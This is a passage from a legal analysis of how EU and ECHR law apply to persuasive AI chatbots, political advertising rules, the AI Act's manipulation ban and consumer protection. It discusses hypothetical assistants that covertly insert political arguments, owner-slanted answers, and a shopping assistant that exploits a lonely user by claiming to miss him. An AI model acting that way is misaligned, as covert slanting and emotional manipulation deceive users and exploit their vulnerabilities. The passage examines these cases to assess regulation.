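The duty in *Bradshaw* concerns interference by a hostile state, so it does not cover a domestic party that runs a persuasive chatbot or a domestic company that slants its assistant. Those speakers can claim free expression, and the court most wants opinions to circulate freely during elections. The guarantee also covers only elections to a legislature. The European Court of Human Rights noted that Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union fell outside it, and a vote on a single ballot measure would too.

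In a 2012 case brought by the Communist Party of Russia and others over biased election coverage on the main television channels, the court held that the state had a duty to open up the media to different viewpoints. Russia still won, because it had taken some steps to give the opposition airtime. A voter could argue by analogy that a government must act if one slanted AI assistant comes to dominate political information. But the Russian case was about getting the opposition heard, and requiring a government to shield voters from a persuasive speaker would extend that duty considerably.

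Proof would be another obstacle. In a 2007 case from Latvia about parties that had exceeded their spending limits, the court thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to establish how many votes the extra advertising had won. Experiments can now estimate how far an average conversation moves opinions, but they cannot show that a particular assistant changed who won a seat. De Naeyer suggests that the court may take up domestic disinformation next. Until then, the law depends heavily on who is behind a slanted assistant. *Bradshaw* does not apply if the owner favors a party out of conviction, but the state may have to respond if a hostile government secretly pays for the same slant and the threat to the election is serious enough.

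## Limits on targeting political ads: EU Regulation 2024/900

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) is milder than Britain's ban on political advertising on television. It allows political ads in every medium, but advertisers must disclose who is paying, and online they may use personal data to choose their audience only under strict conditions. The regulation binds all 27 member countries directly and has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Google and Meta, the largest sellers of political ads, stopped carrying them in the EU shortly before that date, so the law's first year mostly shows the effects of their leaving.

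### What counts as a political ad

A message from a party, a candidate, an elected official or anyone acting for them is political advertising unless it is purely private or purely commercial. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives an example of each exception in a draft of its *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025): a candidate announcing a daughter's wedding and a local politician advertising a hotel he owns.

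A message from anyone else counts as a political ad if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, how people vote, or the making of a law or regulation. Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) explain in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission's final guidelines require the message to be both liable and designed to have that influence. Such a message is therefore not a political ad if it sways an election without being designed to.

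In either case, the message must also be of a kind that people normally pay for, come from an organization's own staff, or belong to a contracted advertising campaign. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity don't count as political advertising. Content under editorial responsibility doesn't either, unless a third party pays for it.

The definition covers lawmaking as well as elections, so a charity that pays to promote an amendment to a health bill is a political advertiser. Before the law took full effect, Eva Simon, writing for the civil liberties group Liberties, objected that its vague wording could cover ordinary advocacy campaigns and civic discussions.

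### Labels, foreign sponsors and fines

Anyone who publishes a political ad as a service must label it as political. The label must also name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, identify the election or law concerned, and state whether the advertiser targeted the ad. It must point to a longer transparency notice that gives the amount spent, whether the money came from inside or outside the EU, and, where feasible, how many people saw the ad. A publisher that can't promptly supply missing information must take the ad down.

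Online political ads must also go into a public European repository. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* page reports that a pilot version opened on October 12, 2026, a year after the other rules took effect.

In the three months before a vote, companies may sell advertising about it only to EU citizens, permanent residents who can vote in it, and organizations established in the EU that are not under foreign control. National governments set the fines for breaking these rules, up to 6 percent of the offender's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. The law sets no minimum fine, and Bressanelli and Bernardi warn that advertising companies could settle in the most lenient country.

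### The conditions for using personal data

Online advertisers may use personal data to target political ads at particular people only under three conditions. The organization in charge of the data must have collected it from those people themselves, which rules out buying a list of voters or magazine subscribers. They must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. And the advertiser may not profile them using sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health, even if they agree.

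The last rule also applies to guesses. A company that uses the pages people visit to sort them into likely conservatives and likely socialists is profiling them by political opinion, even if it gives the groups other names or often guesses wrong.

Someone who refuses consent must still be able to use the service, without political ads. Advertisers may not use the data of anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. Where the voting age is 18, for example, they may target someone a few months short of 18 but not someone they know is 15. Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to decide who gets which version.

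An American court would probably treat a consent rule limited to political ads as content-based, much as the Supreme Court treated Vermont's rule on drug marketing.

### Why Google and Meta left

Meta stopped delivering ads about politics, elections and social issues in the EU on October 6, 2025. In its announcement, *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, the company complained of "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". It objected most specifically to the limits on targeting, which it expected to make ads less relevant to viewers. Meta said it had to choose between selling a product that worked for neither advertisers nor users, which regulators might still reject, and leaving the market.

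Google objected mainly to the law's definition of political advertising. According to Bressanelli and Bernardi, the company argued that the law could cover ads on so many issues that nobody could reliably identify them at scale.

Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, replied for the Commission. He told the European Parliament that the law does not ban political advertising and that the Commission was monitoring the companies' decisions.

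Google has a point about ads on social issues, because whether a campaign for home insulation is political may depend on what a parliament is debating that month. The argument is weaker for Meta, which had been checking the identity of political advertisers since 2018 and already included social issues in its political category. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political ads, argues that the platforms would probably have stayed if the law had required only transparency and identity checks. That fits Meta's complaint better than Google's, since Google would still have had to decide which ads were political under the same definition.

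Meta also gave up little revenue by ending political ads in the EU. Bressanelli and Bernardi report that parties in all 27 member countries spent a total of about €9 million on Facebook and Instagram ads for the 2024 European Parliament elections. This supports the prediction by the judges in the Maryland newspaper case that websites would drop political ads once the paperwork cost more than the ads earned.

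### The ads that kept appearing

Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was an early test of the companies' own bans on political ads. Bressanelli and Bernardi report that some of these ads still ran during the campaign before anyone identified them as political.

Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), written with the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, follows a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok, or "dog adventures". Between February 20 and April 10, the page ran 121 paid political ads promoting five AI-generated videos. Meta recognized all of them as political and removed individual ads, but the page kept publishing identical ones. In 96 percent of the observed cases, the replacement appeared the day the previous ad ended or the day after.

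Meta still did better than Google. It responded to reports in less than a day on average, and within one or two hours on election day. Political Capital reported 15 ads to Google with nearly the same content as ads Meta had removed, and Google took down none of them.

The problem extended beyond Hungary. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found that Irish politicians were still advertising on Meta in September, although the company rejects such ads when it learns of them.

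A political ad that evades a company's ban is unlikely to carry the required label, because the advertiser has avoided declaring it as political. In at least that respect, it is worse for voters than a lawful ad. Google also deleted seven years of EU political ads from its public archive, so researchers lost old records before the new European repository was ready, even though the law was meant to increase transparency. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a company that refuses political ads would still have to ask advertisers whether their ads are political.

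### Who lost reach

When the withdrawals took effect, the communication researcher Claes de Vreese told Euronews that small parties and lower-ranked candidates might suffer most, because prominent politicians already have followers who see their posts for free.

The pattern in Germany appears to be different. Parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election, according to Who Targets Me. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75 percent, or roughly €385,000. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the center-right CDU and center-left SPD each spent about five times as much. Before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, all parties spent effectively nothing on online ads.

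The two accounts are compatible because the effect of losing paid ads depends on how much a party relied on them. But Who Targets Me also concludes that the loss of ads probably helped shape the result in Saxony-Anhalt. Spending figures can't establish that, because they show who bought ads but not how many votes the ads won, and the AfD may have spent little because its free posts already reached many people. A better test would compare each party's total audience, paid and unpaid, before and after the withdrawals.

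Charities and campaign groups lost the same tool. EPD's *TTPA Cheatsheet* (2026), a guide for these groups, describes platform policies as "where the real barrier arises". A group willing to label its ads and disclose its funding still can't run them on Meta's platforms.

### Three chatbots under the Regulation

The lawmakers wrote the definition mainly with ads in mind, but it is broad enough to cover some chatbots.

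| | Is it political advertising? | Must it carry a label? | Do the limits on personal data apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party's own chatbot | Yes | Not if the party publishes it itself | Yes, if the party uses data to target voters |
| A paid political answer in a general assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the answer is targeted |
| An owner's unpaid slant | Probably, if it is deliberate and aimed at a vote or a law | No | Only if the slant depends on personal data |

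A party's chatbot falls within the definition of political advertising because the party is a political actor. But the labeling rules apply only when someone publishes ads as a service. The draft guidance treats a party that posts on its own account as acting in-house, even if it paid a public relations firm to prepare the post. By the same logic, a party could put a chatbot on its own website without the label, although voters would usually know whose website it was.

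The status of the company that rents out the model is less clear. The law exempts "ancillary" services, including computer services, if they have no direct influence on an ad's content. The exemption fits a language model badly because the model writes every sentence of the ad, but the company may not know that a political party is using it.

It is harder to say whether a chatbot targets a voter simply by answering her. The law defines targeting as using personal data to address an ad only to a specific person or group. Suppose a woman tells a party's chatbot that she is a Catholic nurse who distrusts the government, and the chatbot chooses its arguments accordingly. On a literal reading, the party has used her data to send a political ad to her alone. The party may also have profiled her by religion and political opinion, which would be unlawful even with her consent.

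A court should prefer a narrower reading. She started the conversation, so the party did not use her data to select her, and answering what someone says is a normal part of political discussion. The law also requires any limit on free expression to be proportionate. The party's case would be weaker if it stored her answers and used them the next month to decide what to send her. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, was still preparing guidelines on targeting that could settle the question.

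The regulation most clearly covers paid answers in a general assistant. Its introduction lists sponsored search results and promotion built into other content as forms of political advertising. If a party pays an assistant's owner to have the assistant mention its tax plan, the party is the sponsor and the owner is the publisher, with all of a publisher's labeling and record-keeping duties. An energy company that pays for favorable answers about a pending climate law is also a sponsor. The publisher must explain in the ad's notice whether AI helped target or deliver the ad, but this law doesn't require it to disclose that AI wrote the ad.

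If the repository had to hold every version of a paid answer, it would create the same privacy problem as Washington State's advertising records. Here too, it would be better to keep only the sponsor's instructions and a few sample answers.

An owner who slants an assistant without being paid to largely escapes the law. If the slant is deliberate and aimed at an election or a pending law, it probably counts as an in-house activity. But in-house activities need no label, and the data limits don't apply if every user gets the same slant. An accidental slant falls outside the definition of political advertising because nobody designed it to influence anyone. The ban on foreign sponsors doesn't apply either, since it restricts selling a service to a sponsor and there is no sale here.

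The owner might also claim that its answers are editorial content. It would then have to accept editorial responsibility for them, which AI companies may be reluctant to do.

A slant that varies with the user's opinions is legally riskier for the assistant's owner than one that is the same for everyone. In the eight-week covert experiment, the assistant had to know each person's view of basic income to argue against that view. A company that did this in the EU while a parliament was debating basic income would probably be profiling users by political opinion. The law would then forbid this scheme, even though it moved people very little in the experiment, but would not forbid slanting every user's answers toward the same side.

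### Whether the law silenced anyone

Critics of the law can say that it left parties and charities unable to buy lawful ads on the most important platforms. Its defenders can reply that it bans no message and that Google and Meta chose to leave. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, a commentary for the German site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) considers the withdrawal calculated and thinks politicians should work toward more democratic social media instead of discussing when they can advertise on Google and Meta again.

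The companies had a choice, and they may well have wanted to make the law look bad. But a government shares responsibility when it makes a service unprofitable and companies stop offering it. Lawmakers should have seen the risk, because Google and Meta had already stopped taking political ads in Washington State over a less demanding law.

The loss of these ads is also harder to justify than the ban in the Animal Defenders case. Britain kept political ads off television to stop wealthy groups from dominating debate. The EU wanted political ads to remain available and become more transparent, so their disappearance serves none of the law's stated aims. Parties can still post for free and advertise elsewhere. That would help the law survive a legal challenge, but it does little to justify the policy.

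The Commission seems to accept that there are problems with the regulation. McGrath met companies and other interested groups on November 4, 2026, to discuss making the law clearer and easier to comply with, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*.

### What limits on targeting can achieve

The law's introduction warns that advertisers use personal data to exploit voters' vulnerabilities and manipulate the electorate. In the largest experiments, however, chatbots were barely more persuasive when they had details about the listener, so limiting messages tailored to a profile will do little to make machine persuasion less powerful.

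Two better reasons for the limits would hold even if tailoring ads had no effect on anyone's opinion. First, people may not want a party to know their religion or health. Second, a party that shows each group a different ad can make conflicting promises, and rivals will find it harder to notice. But a public archive addresses the second problem and restricts speech less.

Meta's argument has a similar weakness. If tailored wording adds so little, advertisers would lose little by giving it up. But they would miss the help in finding receptive people, which the experiments on wording did not measure.

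That loss may matter more for campaign chatbots than for ordinary ads. In the American cost study, nearly all the money went to finding people to talk to, and two of the three methods relied on ads on Meta's platforms. European parties can no longer openly buy such ads, so even a chatbot that costs almost nothing to run may reach few people. This limits honest chatbots as much as deceptive ones and favors companies whose assistants people already use every day.

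## Bans on manipulative techniques: the EU AI Act and consumer law

The EU's rules on political targeting limit which personal data an advertiser may use. Two other areas of EU law regulate how a message influences its recipient. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that manipulate people into significantly harmful decisions. Consumer law bans unfair sales practices even if the harm is small. Such rules are easier to defend when they are applied to advertising, because the European Court of Human Rights gives governments far more latitude to restrict advertising than political argument.

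### Why Strasbourg tolerates limits on advertising

According to humanrights.is' *Commercial Speech*, the European Court of Human Rights protects advertising less because the values behind Article 10 mainly concern political ideas, in the broadest sense. The judges also doubt that they understand local markets better than national authorities do. In *Markt Intern Verlag GmbH and Klaus Beermann v. Germany* (1989), a trade bulletin had accurately reported that a mail-order firm failed to refund a customer, and had asked retailers about similar experiences. The court split evenly, and its president's casting vote upheld an order against repeating the criticism. The court reasoned that unfair competition is a complex and changing field, and that an accurate account of one incident can suggest a general practice. Several dissenting judges warned that giving national authorities such wide discretion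 considerably restricts commercial expression in practice.

In *Casado Coca v. Spain* (1994), the Barcelona bar had disciplined a lawyer for notices that gave little more than his name, profession and contact details. The court found no violation, although the notices misled nobody. It thought the bar and the Spanish courts were better placed than it was to weigh the public's interest in finding a lawyer against the dignity of the profession.

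States' margin of appreciation in regulating advertising has limits. In *Krone Verlag GmbH & Co. KG v. Austria (No. 3)* (2003), Austrian courts had barred a newspaper from advertising that it cost less than a rival unless it also explained how the two papers' coverage differed. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated the newspaper's right to free expression, because requiring so much explanation would defeat the purpose of comparing prices. A law that required an AI shopping assistant to list every drawback of a product before recommending it could fail for the same reason.

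### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It binds both the companies that supply an AI system and the organizations that use it. The European Commission's February 2025 *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that an authority must establish five things to find a breach of the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a).

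1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example through images too brief to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. Deceptive ones present false or misleading information. No human has to intend any of this, because a system can learn to manipulate or deceive during training.
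2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behavior. Either is enough, so an authority that can prove the aim does not also have to prove that the system achieved it.
3. The distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission takes this to mean a substantial reduction, and includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. Authorities normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but they may look at a particular person if the manipulation is highly tailored.
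4. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission thinks it sufficient that the technique is likely to have this result. The law's own words are "thereby causing them to take a decision", so a court could demand an actual decision.
5. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to. The main types are physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which wider harm to society may compound.

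Article 5(1)(b) separately protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. An authority must show that the system exploited the vulnerability, distorted the person's behavior and made significant harm likely, but it does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to decide.

Companies that break either prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

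The harm requirement is poorly suited to mass persuasion. If an assistant manipulates a million people into wasting €20 each, they lose €20 million in total. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant, and a €20 loss rarely is.

### What the Commission accepts as persuasion

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the guidelines describe as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert. A company is persuading if it analyzes customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better, but manipulating if it secretly detects their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Personalized advertising is not manipulative in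 itself, and political advertisers who follow the EU's targeting rules are less likely to violate the ban.

The guidelines also describe persuasion as benefiting both sides, which is a poor test for politics. A political party may honestly seek the vote of someone who would be worse off under its tax plan. A message that does not fit the guidelines' description of persuasion is still lawful unless all the elements of the ban are present.

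Another example in the guidelines is more worrying for campaigns. In it, a system counts as manipulative when it uses personal data to tailor "highly persuasive messages" and influences people to the point of significant harm. If strong persuasion and personal data were enough to make a technique manipulative, many ordinary campaign chatbots would meet the first element of the ban. A court should require something more, such as concealment or exploiting a weakness.

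### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. This duty was originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The chatbot notice is not one of those rules and appears to have kept its original date.

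The European Commission expects such notices to reduce deception, but accepts that a chatbot may deceive people even with a notice. A company therefore can't defend a manipulative assistant just by pointing to its label. In the labeling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, telling readers that AI wrote a message did not make it noticeably less persuasive.

### The average consumer and Compass Banca

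The EU already regulated sales through the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to make the average consumer make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. The directive has no significant-harm threshold, so it could cover an assistant that gets each user to waste €20. A seller can also break the rules by presenting accurate information in a misleading way. But the directive applies only to dealings between businesses and consumers, so it does not cover a political party asking for votes.

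In EU consumer law, the average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Judges can decide how this hypothetical person would react without a survey. Hinrichs notes that scholars have increasingly criticized the concept, particularly for digital markets. Real shoppers get tired, trust familiar voices and choose differently when a seller rewords the same offer.

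The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in *Compass Banca* (2024). An Italian bank sold personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and customers signed both contracts with no time in between (Emiliou, 2024, *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou*). The Italian competition authority judged this practice aggressive. An Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was the rational chooser of older economics or someone with limited information and predictable biases.

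The judges avoided choosing between economic theories. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), they held that a reasonably well-informed person can still have cognitive biases that impair a decision. They also held that the mere risk of a bias does not prove a practice materially distorted behavior. Selling the two products together was not aggressive in itself, because it did not involve harassment, coercion or undue influence. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) adds that it could still be misleading, depending on how the bank presented the offer.

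After this ruling, an authority can use psychological research against a sales chatbot without arguing that its customers are unusually gullible. The authority still has to connect the bias to the practice. A randomized comparison of the chatbot with and without the suspect technique would be good evidence, and the company could easily run one.

The average-consumer standard is awkward to apply to a system that treats every customer differently. The directive makes some allowance for groups vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. BEUC, a European consumer organization, asks in its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a definition that reflects every consumer's potential vulnerability online.

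### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would partly meet that request. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member country, while keeping the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices. The proposal is not yet law, and Parliament and the member governments have not taken positions on it.

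EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the vulnerability test would extend to any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business model. The ban would clearly cover a hidden cancel button, but it is less clear whether a chatbot's sentences are part of its interface. Lawmakers should settle this before they adopt the text.

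The proposal would also ban advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health or religion, and profile-based advertising to anyone the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but this ban does not appear in the article on advertising.

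Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposed Act would expressly count continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. This small change could matter for chatbots, because an authority could then act against an assistant that manipulates people into staying in a conversation, even if they buy nothing. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, see manipulative design as a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes parts of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much responsibility with users.

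### Three assistants under Article 5

Three hypothetical systems persuade in different ways. A party's chatbot openly argues for a pension reform, making only true statements but leaving out the reform's cost. A man tells a shopping assistant that he has been lonely since his divorce, and whenever he stops buying, it says it misses him. A general assistant slips arguments for basic income into answers about household budgets, as in the eight-week covert experiment.

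| Element | One-sided party chatbot | Lonely shopper | Unrequested arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Probably not | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Objective or effect of distorting behavior | Hard to prove | Probably yes | Objective arguable, effect tiny |
| Impaired ability to decide | Hard to prove | Plausible | Hard to prove |
| A decision that would not otherwise have happened | Possible to show with an experiment | Possible to show from his purchases | Hard to prove |
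| Significant harm | Very hard to prove | Depends on his losses | Very hard to prove |

The party's chatbot should be lawful. An authority could argue that it misleads by omission, since even accurate facts can deceive under consumer law, but voters know whose chatbot it is, and parties have always left out the cost of their promises. Harm would be harder to establish, because an official would have to decide that the reform is bad in order to find that voting for it harms people. The European Court of Human Rights also gives states little room to restrict political speech, which supports the same conclusion.

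The authority's strongest case is against the shopping assistant. It exploits a weakness that the man revealed, and it may also deceive him about having feelings. His loneliness does not bring him under Article 5(1)(b), because the guidelines class loneliness as something anyone may experience, not as a social or economic situation. According to the guidelines, exploiting it may still violate Article 5(1)(a). If he spends €40 on a sweater, the harm is too small to violate Article 5(1)(a). If he runs up several thousand euros of debt, or becomes so dependent on the assistant that his health suffers, the authority has a good case.

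Consumer law would protect him sooner. Authorities deciding whether a practice is aggressive consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. The company could argue that it didn't know of the misfortune because no employee read the conversation. That argument should fail when the company built the assistant to act on what customers tell it.

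The assistant that inserts political arguments easily meets the first element because its purpose is hidden. The technique is not subliminal like a flashed image, since the user can read every sentence. The remaining elements are difficult to establish. The guidelines require more than a minor influence, and the experiment found almost no effect. The company's written instruction would help to prove its objective, but a person who becomes more supportive of basic income has suffered no obvious harm.

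A consumer authority might do better by ignoring the politics and treating the claim that an assistant is impartial as misleading advertising. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a user's choice to keep using the assistant would be a relevant decision, and the authority would not have to ask whether anyone's opinion of basic income changed.

### Whether a rule about technique is neutral

The best argument for such rules is that officials can enforce them without taking sides. A ban on inserting hidden arguments applies equally to supporters and opponents of basic income and leaves both free to make the same arguments openly.

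Article 5 is not entirely neutral about content, because whether a technique meets the harm requirement can depend on the message. In one of the European Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot lawfully uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. In another, a chatbot exploits migrants' discontent to push them toward extremist views, which the guidelines treat as exploiting a vulnerable group. Few people would object to either result, but the results differ partly because of what each chatbot persuades people to think or do.

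Dropping the harm requirement would make the ban more neutral and much broader. Lawmakers could instead limit the ban to harms that officials can assess without judging an opinion, such as injury, debt or serious psychological damage. Most political persuasion would then fall outside it, and covert political persuasion would need its own rule, such as a duty to disclose any instruction to take sides.

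Vagueness is another serious objection. The Act defines none of the three techniques, and Heise's *AI Act in practice* reports that the Act's undefined terms leave companies and authorities uncertain about what is allowed. The guidelines help, but the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) makes clear that they are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final word. Article 10 requires a law to be clear enough for people to foresee its consequences, and a party facing a large fine for "purposefully manipulative" messages could argue that the Act does not meet this requirement.

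Vague wording also gives officials discretion. National authorities enforce Article 5 case by case, and a government that controls its regulator could have an opposition party's chatbot investigated during a campaign. Even if the investigation found no violation, the party might switch the chatbot off until after the vote. The Commission recommends a narrow interpretation, which reduces this danger but leaves most covert persuasion outside the ban.

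### Whether an American court would accept the ban

If an American state copied Article 5(1)(a), its ban on deceptive techniques would be the most likely to survive a constitutional challenge, at least as applied to sales, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The ban on subliminal techniques would have some support in the 1989 Nevada case, in which the judge held that subliminal messages were not protected speech, but that trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

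The ban on manipulative techniques would be harder to defend. Officials could apply it only by asking how the words affected the listener, even though the state would call it a neutral rule about method. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a limit on protest signs near embassies as content-based because it aimed to shield diplomats from the signs' message. A court would probably treat the manipulation ban the same way and apply strict scrutiny, at least outside advertising. Some scholars would give manipulative marketing less protection, but the Supreme Court has not adopted their view, and under *Sorrell* the state may not restrict speech merely because it persuades.

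Vagueness alone could defeat the law. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "political" clothing at polling places because election workers had no workable way to decide what was political, and "purposefully manipulative" is even harder to apply.

The significant-harm requirement would help a state defend the law, because it keeps the law narrow and the state has a strong interest in preventing suicide or financial ruin. It would help little if the state applied the law to a campaign chatbot, because a state can't count a vote for the other side as harm. An American legislature would therefore do better to ban specific sales practices, such as a shopping assistant claiming to be human.
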